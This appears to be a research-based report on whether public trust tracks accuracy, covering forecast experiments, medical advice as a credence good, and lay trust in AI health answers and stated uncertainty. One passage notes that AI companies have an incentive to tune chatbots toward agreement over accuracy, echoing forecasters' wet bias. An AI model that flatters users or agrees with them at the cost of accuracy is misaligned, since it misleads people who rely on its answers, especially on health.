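People may still expect forecast errors to be smaller than they are. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) asked students after each forecast for the least and the most snow that would not surprise them. The average range was about 4.5 inches, a little over two inches on either side of the middle. When the forecasts were wrong, they were off by roughly three inches on average.

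### Adding a probability

Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington who supervised LeClerc's dissertation, has spent years testing whether people benefit from seeing a forecaster's uncertainty. In the road-salting experiment, some students saw only the temperature. Others also saw the probability of freezing, that probability written as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), or advice on whether to salt.

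The ideal rule was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above $1,000/$6,000, or about 17%. The table covers the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first and shows how much worse their decisions were, on average, than this rule.

| What people saw | Expected loss per decision, compared with the ideal rule | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 2.21 |
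| Temperature and probability | $223 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and frequency | $205 | 2.82 |

Adding a probability to the forecast cut avoidable losses by about a third and raised trust by about 0.65 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. The advice made no clear difference, although always following it would have eliminated avoidable losses. Students who ignored it may have done so because it came without reasons and often meant paying for salt on nights that turned out not to freeze.

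LeClerc concludes that stating uncertainty protects both decisions and trust when forecasts get worse. The results support the claim about decisions. When errors doubled, the avoidable loss grew by $264 for people who saw probabilities and by $382 for those who saw only temperatures. Trust fell by amounts that did not differ significantly between the two groups, though people who saw probabilities trusted the forecasts more throughout. Among students who began with the less accurate forecasts, probabilities had no significant effect on either trust or decisions.

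Burgeno and Joslyn later found that including probabilities in forecasts slightly protected trust. Their 398 students advised schools on whether to close because of snow, using slightly altered forecasts from a 2017 storm. Students lost two points for advising a school to close, and six for advising it to stay open if at least six inches fell. Half of the students also saw the probability of six inches or more. After the outcome, their trust averaged 3.99 out of 6, compared with 3.82 for the other students, a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations.

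Each inch of forecast error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by 13% for students who saw a probability and by 17% for those who didn't. If the effect is the same for every inch, a five-inch error would multiply those odds by 1.8 for the first group and 2.2 for the second. Students' decisions improved by only about 0.06 points each.

Forecasters sometimes avoid updating a forecast because they fear that changing it will make people trust them less. In this experiment, trust was slightly higher when the second forecast differed from the first. In earlier experiments from the same laboratory, which used smaller changes and less realistic forecasts, trust was lower when the forecast changed.

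These benefits seem to depend on the probabilities being calibrated. Burgeno and Joslyn mention an earlier experiment in which the predicted event happened half the time regardless of the stated probability, and adding the probability to the forecast had no effect.

Even calibrated probabilities can discourage people from protecting themselves against an unlikely but costly event. In LeClerc's experiment, salting the roads was the better choice when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%. But people who saw the probability salted less often than those who didn't, perhaps because a one-in-five chance didn't sound high enough to justify paying for it.

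Most participants were psychology students, who may be more comfortable with percentages than the general public is. However, Joslyn (2021) reports in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* that the benefits of numerical probabilities don't depend on higher education.

### False alarms

Many emergency planners worry that people will stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings have been false alarms, in which no tornado struck the warned area.

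The best-known evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009). They note that earlier research had found little sign of one. Using records from 1986 onward, they compared tornado casualties in parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor that a tornado is more likely to kill people where the false-alarm rate is above average (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*).

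Casualty records can't show that people had stopped heeding warnings, because forecasters may issue more false alarms where tornadoes are hard to predict, and those tornadoes might be deadlier anyway. LeClerc cites a study of warnings from 2009 to 2011 in which people inside the warned area were no more likely to seek shelter than people outside it. False alarms are only one possible reason for this poor response.

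The official false-alarm rate can also differ greatly from a household's experience. If 26 of every 100 warnings are followed by a tornado, and each tornado hits 1% of the homes in the warned area, the official false-alarm rate is 74%, but a given home escapes damage after 99.7% of warnings. If forecasters reduced the official rate to 50%, the home would still escape damage after 99.5% of warnings. People who count a warning as a false alarm whenever their own home is spared would hardly notice the improvement, though people who follow the local news might.

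LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, studied false alarms in a controlled experiment. In a 60-night version of the road-salting game with a $5,000 penalty, a computer advised most of the 388 students when to salt. Depending on the group, it advised salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. The best threshold was 20%. The numbers of missed freezes below are calculated from the counts in LeClerc's dissertation.

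| Threshold for advising salt | Advice that was a false alarm | Freezing nights missed (out of 18) | Final budget if people followed all the advice | Trust (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | $14,000 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | $15,000 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | $10,000 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | $0 | 2.76 |

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, as the cry-wolf hypothesis predicts, but it did not track the quality of the advice. The 40% version missed 11 of the 18 freezes and would have bankrupted anyone who followed it, yet people trusted it at least as much as the best version. Their behaviour was more sensible than their trust ratings, since their decisions matched its advice no more closely than those of people who saw no advice.

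Even the best version was wrong 64% of the times it advised salting. When protection is cheap and the danger is serious, a good warning system has to give many false alarms, so a falling false-alarm rate can mean the warnings have become less useful.

Adding the probability of freezing to the best version's advice improved decisions and made people follow the advice more. It also seemed to raise trust, from 2.42 to 2.83, though this could be due to chance. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on decisions, trust or how much people followed the advice. LeClerc concludes that forecasters should state probabilities instead of trying to reduce false alarms. However, the comparison was a weak test of reducing false alarms, because the higher threshold cut their rate only from 64% to 60%.

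The Christian Science Monitor reports that US tornado forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing a warning to reduce false alarms, so they now miss more tornadoes and give people less notice. Their underlying skill has not changed. If fewer false alarms led people to trust the forecasters more, that trust would reflect a choice about which errors to make, not better forecasting.

### What carries over to AI answers

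A rain forecast has one clear outcome, though Bickel and Kim still had to decide which rain gauge to use, which hours to include and how much rain was too little to count. AI answers are harder to score because one answer often makes many claims. Researchers can draw a reliability diagram for a chatbot by giving it test questions with known answers and recording its stated confidence, but a user who rarely learns which answers were right doesn't have the data to draw one.

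The Weather Channel kept no archive of its forecasts, but outsiders could grade them by copying them from its website every day and comparing them with government rainfall records. Because the question stayed the same, the 2011 study could also show how the forecasts' bias had changed since 2006. People auditing chatbots can save the answers too, but they have to determine for themselves whether each one is correct, and the questions usually change from one audit to the next.

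AI companies face the same incentive that led to the wet bias. Viewers complained about unexpected rain but not unexpected sunshine, and Naveed and Fain's participants gave lower trust ratings to the chatbot version that put accuracy ahead of agreement. A company that judges its product by customer satisfaction therefore has a reason to make it less accurate. Independent accuracy scores can counter that incentive, as long as someone keeps publishing them.

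If LeClerc's order effect is real and extends to chatbots, people who started with the error-prone models of 2023 may trust today's models less than newcomers do, even when both groups get equally good answers. A survey could look for this by asking people when they first used a chatbot and what share of chatbot answers they now expect to be right. However, early users may differ from newcomers in other ways.

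## Medical advice, where errors are hard to see

People can check a day's weather forecast by evening, but they may never learn whether medical advice was right. Their trust in doctors therefore depends heavily on things they can judge, such as how clearly a doctor explains. AI health answers pose the same problem. In experiments, people trusted poor AI answers nearly as much as good ones, and they often failed to pick out the correct part of what a chatbot told them.

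### Why patients seldom find out

Most minor illnesses pass whatever the patient does. Suppose 80% of people with a certain cough recover within two weeks after bad advice and 85% after good advice. A patient who thinks the advice is equally likely to be good or bad, and then recovers within two weeks, should raise the chance that it was good only from 50% to about 52%. A clinic would have to compare about 900 patients who got good advice with about 900 who got bad advice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

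Recovery also has many possible causes. A patient may rest, take a drug and give up alcohol in the same week, and can't know what would have happened with different advice. Medical researchers address this by randomly assigning treatments to large groups, which one patient can't do.

Medical advice can determine whether the patient gets any feedback on it. If a patient is told that a mole is harmless and does not see a doctor, a mistake may not come to light for years, whereas a patient told to have it checked finds out within weeks.

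Economists call a service like medical advice a credence good, a term from *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). A shopper can judge a coat before buying it and a restaurant meal after eating it, but a patient may be unable to judge a treatment even after receiving it. The expert who sells the treatment also decides whether the patient needs it, so careless or dishonest sellers can keep their customers. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich, and 28% of them recommended some. A real patient who accepted would have had a healthy tooth afterwards, and so no reason to suspect that the treatment was unnecessary.

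### Whether trust in doctors follows quality

Patients' opinions of their care can be almost unrelated to its technical quality. In *Patients' Global Ratings of Their Health Care Are Not Associated with the Technical Quality of Their Care*, Chang, Hays and colleagues (2006) used medical records and interviews to work out how much of the recommended care each of 236 frail older Americans had received. Patients gave higher ratings when their doctors communicated better, but technical quality made no significant difference.

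*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) followed nearly 52,000 US adults and found that the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied, after adjusting for health and other factors. Sicker people may see their doctors more often and grow closer to them in ways the adjustment missed, so the result doesn't show that pleasant doctors harm patients.

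Ratings are more informative about some other aspects of care. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reviewed 55 studies and found that good patient experience usually went together with safer and more effective care. Patients can see whether a ward is clean and whether staff answer the call bell, but not whether a diagnosis is correct. Averaging many patients' ratings also removes much of the noise that remains in a single patient's opinion.

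Trust can also change much faster than quality is likely to. Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 440,000 people for *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic in a 50-State Survey of US Adults*. The share with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. April 2020 may have been an unusual high point, since many people saw hospital staff as heroes early in the pandemic.

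People who explained their low trust mentioned profit motives, poor care and negligence, outside influence, and discrimination. Some of these are reasonable grounds for distrust when patients can't easily judge the advice themselves, because a doctor who profits from a treatment may recommend it too often. But the reasons are mostly about motives, and only the complaints of poor care bear directly on whether the advice is right. Trust was lower among women, Black respondents, rural residents and people with less education or income, even after the team adjusted for partisanship. People with more trust were much more likely to have had COVID-19 and flu vaccines, though the survey can't show that trust was the cause.

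Doctors don't always know when they are wrong either. Patients stop coming both when they recover and when they give up and go elsewhere, so a doctor may count both as successes. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (2013), Meyer, Payne and colleagues asked 118 general physicians to diagnose four written cases. The physicians were right 55% of the time on the two easier cases and 6% on the two harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

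If 6.4 out of 10 means a 64% chance of being right, the physicians were overconfident by about 58 percentage points on the hard cases. More confident physicians also requested fewer further tests. The study used only four written cases, and the physicians had no patient to examine. Still, a patient who relied on the doctor's apparent confidence would have had almost no warning that a case was hard.

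### What stands in for feedback

Because patients can't judge each piece of advice, other people check doctors for them. Governments license only those who pass exams and complete supervised training. Courts can award damages, a second doctor can review a diagnosis, and colleagues can audit records.

None of these safeguards catches every error. Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991) matched malpractice claims to hospital records in New York and found that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim. Second opinions do find errors, at least in difficult cases. *Extent of Diagnostic Agreement among Medical Referrals* (Van Such, Lohr and colleagues, 2017) studied 286 patients who went to the Mayo Clinic for a second opinion. The final diagnosis was clearly different for 21% of them, the same for only 12%, and a refinement of the original for most of the rest. Ivers, Jamtvedt and colleagues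 (2012) reviewed 140 trials for Cochrane and found that auditing doctors' work and showing them the results typically raised compliance with recommended practice by only about four percentage points.

Only parts of this system apply to chatbots. They pass medical licensing exams, but a medical licence also requires years of supervised work with patients. It is less clear whom a patient could sue over a chatbot's advice. Users can get a second opinion from a doctor. In a poll by the health policy non-profit KFF (2026), 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider. But people whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured have the least reason to follow up, so second opinions are least likely to catch the most dangerous mistakes.

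Chatbots are easier to audit than doctors because an auditor can put the same case to a chatbot many times with small changes. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health this way with 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The tool, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, lets users upload their medical records and ask how urgently they need care.

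The chatbot underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. It also recommended more than home care in 65% of non-urgent cases where home care would have been enough, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026), which cites the same test.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way a test presents its cases affects such figures. In its partial replication with 17 scenarios, GPT-5.2 chose the right level of care 67% of the time when the messages resembled a real patient's and 61% when they were minimal. The difference is five answers out of 85, which could be chance, and neither score is reassuring.

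Ordinary users would have trouble noticing even a 52% failure rate in emergencies. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about symptoms and 20 of them have an emergency. The chatbot misses ten of the emergencies and correctly reassures the 980 people who don't have one. Its reassurance is then right for 980 of 990 people, or 99% of the time. Users who judged it by their own experience would trust it, and only an audit that concentrated on emergencies would reveal the problem.

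Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School and had no part in the ChatGPT Health test, said that independent evaluation "should be routine, not optional", according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. Nothing yet ensures that the people who might act on such an evaluation will see it. A hospital can act on an audit of its doctors, but chatbot users have to come across the results in the news.

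### Growing use and divided trust

OpenAI reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT a health question every day, according to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). In the United States, the share of adults who use AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, and the share who never do fell from 63% to 41%, according to a later KFF (2026) poll.

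Trust is harder to follow, because each poll reports it for a different group.

| Poll | Group | Trust AI for health information |
|---|---|---|
| KFF, June 2024 | All US adults | 29% |
| KFF, June 2024 | People who use AI for any purpose | 36% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | People who used AI for physical health advice in the past year | 69% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | Everyone else | 18% |
| West Health–Gallup, late 2025 | People who used AI for health in the past 30 days | About 33% |

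Trust in AI health advice among all adults changed little between KFF's 2024 and 2026 polls. In 2026, 29% of adults had used AI for physical health advice. Of these, 69% trusted it, compared with 18% of other adults, so about 33% of all adults trusted it (0.29 × 69% + 0.71 × 18%). That is four points above the 2024 figure for all adults, a difference within sampling error. The figures for users alone, 36% in 2024 and 69% in 2026, aren't directly comparable because the 2024 group included people who used AI only for recipes or emails, while the 2026 group had chosen it for their health. As in the Quinnipiac polls about AI information in general, use grew much faster than trust.

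KFF's 69% and Gallup's third differ largely because of wording. West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information* offers the answer "neither trust nor distrust". Swenson and Sanders (2026), in *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, report that 33% of recent users chose that answer and 34% expressed distrust. If everyone who chose the neutral answer had leaned towards trust when pressed, Gallup's figure for trust would have been about 66%, close to KFF's. Many users evidently have no firm opinion on whether AI health information is accurate, which is reasonable for people who can't check it.

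People are more confident about their own judgement. In KFF's May 2026 poll, 56% of all adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true from false in AI health information, though experiments suggest that few people can. (ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) attributes the 56% to users only, but KFF's published table covers all adults.) In 2024, 42% were confident about telling true from false in chatbot information of any kind, but the questions differ, so the increase may not be real.

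### How lay readers rate AI medical replies

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments, reported first in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) and later in NEJM AI as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from a health website and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians graded GPT-3's replies, and the team classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

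In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with one reply apiece, without knowing who or what had written it.

| | Doctors' replies | High-accuracy AI replies | Low-accuracy AI replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who judged the reply valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| How well readers understood it (out of 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

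Readers judged 87% of the low-accuracy AI replies to be valid, and rated them about as highly as the doctors' replies. They trusted the high-accuracy replies slightly more, by 0.2 points. Because the ratings varied widely, a reader would have trusted a random high-accuracy reply more than a random low-accuracy one only about 56% of the time, where 50% is chance. That is a little worse than the 59% to 60% that Steyvers and colleagues found for general knowledge.

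The title's claim that people "over trust" AI is less well supported. A reply counted as low accuracy if most of the physicians marked it "maybe" or worse, so some of these replies may have been incomplete rather than wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written them. When six other physicians graded the AI's and the doctors' replies without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, strength or completeness. Physicians who did know the source rated the AI's replies much lower on all three. The lay readers may therefore have been partly right to rate the AI's replies about as highly as the doctors'.

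The doctors' replies were also hard to read. One, on taping fingers for American football, is full of typing errors and warns that tape is "no substitute for a swollen injured digit". GPT-3 wrote more cleanly and readers understood it better, so the experiment may have measured their response to clear writing as much as their response to AI. The readers were only imagining themselves as patients and had no real symptoms to worry about.

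Still, people seem to prefer medical advice attributed to a doctor. In another of the team's experiments, readers trusted high-accuracy AI replies more when they were labeled "Doctor" than when they were labeled "AI", but the label made no such difference for low-accuracy replies. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, describes experiments in which people were less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. It adds that this research mostly measures people's intentions rather than their actions. Readers may therefore discount good answers that are labeled as AI and accept bad ones that aren't.

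### Choosing care with a chatbot

Getting a reply is harder than reading a finished one, because a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the whole process with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They then chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they thought might be responsible.

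The team randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the latter group used a search engine or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
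| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario | 65% | 49% | 56% |

Participants who used the chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. Those who used other sources had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one, which would raise a rate of 33% to 46%. Chatbot users were no better than the others at choosing what to do, and all the groups chose correctly about 43% of the time. Participants tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, whether or not they used a chatbot.

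Some of the errors began with the participants, whose first messages left out important information in 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely. The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described nearly identical symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, one was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but participants listed one in only about a third of cases, so at least some participants passed over correct suggestions. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant, while participants listed 1.3, of which 39% were relevant. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have given them about 34%, so their own judgement added very little.

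People relied on chatbots both too much and too little, keeping wrong suggestions and discarding right ones. Telling them to trust chatbots more, or less, would not have fixed this. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some symptoms and used them to test the chatbot's suggestions, which is closer to what a good doctor does.

An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* calls the comparison with chatbots working alone "somewhat misleading", because people with experience of language models had probably written the queries. The criticism is fair, because a scenario written by doctors already contains the facts that matter, and finding those facts is part of a doctor's job. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this distance between a patient's first message and a finished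 case the "preformulation gap". But someone deciding whether to open ChatGPT or Google needs the comparison with people who used other sources, which doesn't depend on how the chatbots did alone.

Bean and colleagues also gave the chatbots medical exam questions on the same conditions. The chatbots' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. When AI "patients" replaced the participants, their results were better than the human ones and only weakly related to them.

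Ada, an app built to assess symptoms, has done better. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people in Germany how urgently they would seek care in one of 27 cases based on real patients. They then showed each person advice from either ChatGPT or Ada and asked again.

| Source of advice | Right before seeing it | Right after seeing it |
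|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |

Ada had earlier been right on 19 of the 27 cases (70%), which means that people who saw its advice closed about two-thirds of the gap between their own accuracy and the app's. Their trust in the better source was probably not a coincidence. In interviews with a separate group of 24 people, some said they trusted Ada because of its medical knowledge base, worried about the data behind ChatGPT and complained of generic replies. People in the main experiment read a finished page of advice rather than conversing with either system, so badly worded questions can't explain why ChatGPT's advice didn't help them.

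### Evidence from newer models

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and Bean and colleagues tested models that were leading in 2024. Current models are much stronger, and a chatbot that asks the right follow-up questions could avoid many of the failures in the Bean transcripts. Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of either experiment with late-2026 models.

A larger trial in China might help to fill the gap. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is a randomized comparison of people who use the chatbot DeepSeek with people who use a search engine. Its registration lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025, but the results do not seem to be out.

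In a Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 US adults discussed their own health concerns with one of several chatbots before seeing a doctor. Some used a chatbot designed to prepare patients for a visit, and others used a plainer one built on the same model. The specialised chatbot got better ratings from participants and from clinicians who didn't know which version they were reading. The clinicians judged every version medically safe in most conversations.

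However, participants' ratings of their conversations did not correlate significantly with the clinicians' ratings. Tan and colleagues conclude that patients and experts notice different things, both useful. They may be right, because only the patient knows whether a conversation addressed their worry. The lack of correlation also means that a company can't use user satisfaction as evidence of good medical advice. It is weaker evidence that patients can't recognise bad advice, because if nearly all the conversations were safe, there were few bad ones to recognise.

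Recent models still give some poor answers. In a test reported in The Irish Times, a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic" (Houston, 2026, *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*).

### Too high, too low or badly sorted

On average, the public's trust in AI health answers doesn't look badly wrong. In *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, chatbots chose the right level of care 58% to 76% of the time, compared with 47% to 62% for laypeople. Someone with no other help would usually do at least as well by following the chatbot as by deciding alone. The 18% of non-users who trust AI for health information may therefore be too few, particularly since people who can't get medical care have more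 to gain from AI. In KFF's February–March 2026 poll, 19% of those who had used AI for health advice gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

People's trust in chatbots also varies sensibly by subject. In 2024, 54% of adults trusted them on practical tasks such as cooking, 48% on technology, 29% on health and 19% on politics. Higher stakes and fast-changing news justify some of the caution about health and politics.

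People are bad at judging which AI health advice to trust. Readers in Shekar and colleagues' study could barely tell high-accuracy replies from low-accuracy ones, and participants in Bean and colleagues' study could barely tell relevant conditions from irrelevant ones. The first weakness leads people to accept bad advice. The second does too, and it also leads them to miss good advice that is already on the screen. A poll that asks about AI health information as a whole doesn't detect either weakness.

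Patients could most realistically learn to judge when to use AI by the type of question. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) argues that people seeking health information usually know too little medicine to verify a chatbot's output, so the more useful decision may be whether to use one for a particular need. Asking a chatbot to explain the terms in a lab report is fairly safe because a doctor has usually seen the result already. Asking whether chest pain can wait is unsafe because a wrong answer can be fatal and might keep the patient from seeing a doctor who would correct it. KFF found that 19% of adults had used AI in the past year to explain tests, results or diagnoses and 16% to help decide whether to seek care, so the riskier use is nearly as common.

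Users who have trouble telling good medical advice from bad could check it against other sources, but few do. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people who look for health information online, including 63 who used chatbots for it. About 19% of the chatbot users had cross-checked the information they got, and 48% had followed it. Both rates were lower than for search engines or health websites, so people seemed slightly less ready to act on chatbots' advice but no more likely to check it. These differences are uncertain because the survey included so few chatbot users.

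Doctors might help patients sort accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones, but patients also use AI to judge their doctors. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, surveyed 546 people in China who had recently used AI for symptoms and seen a health professional. Those who felt that AI had confirmed or explained a diagnosis tended to trust physicians more. The survey can't show that AI caused the higher trust. Agreement between a doctor and a chatbot can also mislead, because both may well reach the same wrong diagnosis if the patient gave them the same incomplete account of the symptoms.

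In November 2026, Apple began a year-long study of how people trust AI and use it for health advice, according to AppleInsider's *New Apple health study* (2026). To show whether that trust follows accuracy, the study would also need clinicians to grade the answers people receive.

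## Which interface and model behaviours keep trust warranted

A measure for keeping trust warranted succeeds if people accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Making people warier of every answer doesn't achieve this, because they also reject more right answers. For example, a user might accept 85 of 90 right answers and 8 of 10 wrong ones. If a stern warning made them reject a random quarter of the answers they would otherwise accept, they would avoid about two errors but lose about 21 right answers.

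Almost every measure that helps people avoid wrong answers also makes them lose some right ones, so it helps to count how many right answers they lose for each wrong one they avoid. Losing one right answer to avoid three wrong ones is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer does at least a third as much harm as a right one does good. Many studies don't provide these counts because they measure only whether trust rose or fell.

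### Stated uncertainty

Steyvers and colleagues found that readers in their study could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and they tested whether different wording would help. They first measured each model's confidence. A language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability, so for multiple-choice questions they used the probability of the option the model chose. For trivia questions, they showed a small version of GPT-4o its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

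The 301 participants, all in the United States, each estimated the chance that the model was right on 40 questions. Of these, 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. The other 179 saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" and came in three lengths.

| | Model's internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to confidence |
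|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| AUC, PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| AUC, GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers did worse than the models' internal confidence on both measures, and for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 they were mostly overconfident. The choice of questions probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The team spread the questions across levels of model confidence, which made the models err more than usual. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the chosen trivia questions, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they came from, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would look overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUC, which depends only on whether people rated right answers above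 wrong ones.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging whether an answer was correct. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Across the three models, readers' AUC for this judgement was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A", a difference that could be due to chance. A developer could therefore raise trust by making explanations longer.

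Readers' estimates fell when "sure" became "somewhat sure", and fell again at "not sure". The last column of the table estimates what would happen if a model used each phrase only when it fitted the model's confidence. Participants saw the phrases regardless of confidence, so the team calculated this column afterwards from only the ratings where phrase and confidence happened to match. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" up to 65% confidence, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that.

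The team picked these cut-offs because they gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. For readers of GPT-3.5's answers, the average AUC across all the cut-offs tried was 0.65, still better than the 0.59 with ordinary explanations. A further 81 people saw looser rewrites of the ordinary explanations, and the results were similar.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's estimates but not the answers they chose on the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, since a person who knows nothing about a four-option question should keep an answer that is only 40% likely to be right, because the other three average 20% each. Outside a laboratory,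 a doubtful reader could look the answer up, so the experiment may understate the benefit of honest wording.

Telling a model to sound unsure can also introduce errors. GPT-3.5 had the right answer to a question about two carts that collide and stick together. But when the team told it to express doubt, it wrote that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction", which would give readers a false reason to reject the answer.

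Hedging phrases have done better in an experiment where people could give a different answer from the AI's. Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and replies from an imaginary AI search engine. When the replies began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less and answered more accurately. This is the most direct evidence that stating uncertainty can keep trust warranted.

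Numbers are more precise than phrases, and players in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game learned to use them with feedback after every answer. However, Steyvers and colleagues point out that the confidence a model writes when asked is less accurate than its internal probabilities.

### When stated confidence misleads

Honest wording can convey only information the model has. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 86 of them right, and a reader accepts every answer it marks "sure" and rejects every one it marks "not sure".

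| | "Sure" answers that are right | "Not sure" answers that are right | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence follows accuracy | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 14 | 10 of 86 |
| Confidence is unrelated to accuracy | 69 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 11 of 14 | 17 of 86 |

If the model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the reader accepts nearly three times as many errors and rejects more right answers. Poor calibration causes a different problem, even when the model's confidence separates its better answers from its worse ones well. If the model says "95% sure" when it is right 80% of the time, people will use those answers for decisions that need 95% accuracy.

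The internal confidence of current models contains useful information, but little of it reaches the reader. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five downloadable models, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They recorded whether the models hedged unprompted, with phrases such as "I think" or "might", rather than asking for a confidence rating, because unprompted hedging is what an ordinary user would see.

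The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Someone who rejected every hedged answer would therefore avoid about a quarter of the errors and lose about a ninth of the right answers. That is a reasonable trade-off, but it leaves most of the errors in place. The absence of a hedge raises the odds that an answer is right by only 18%. As a predictor of whether an answer was right, the models' wording had an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

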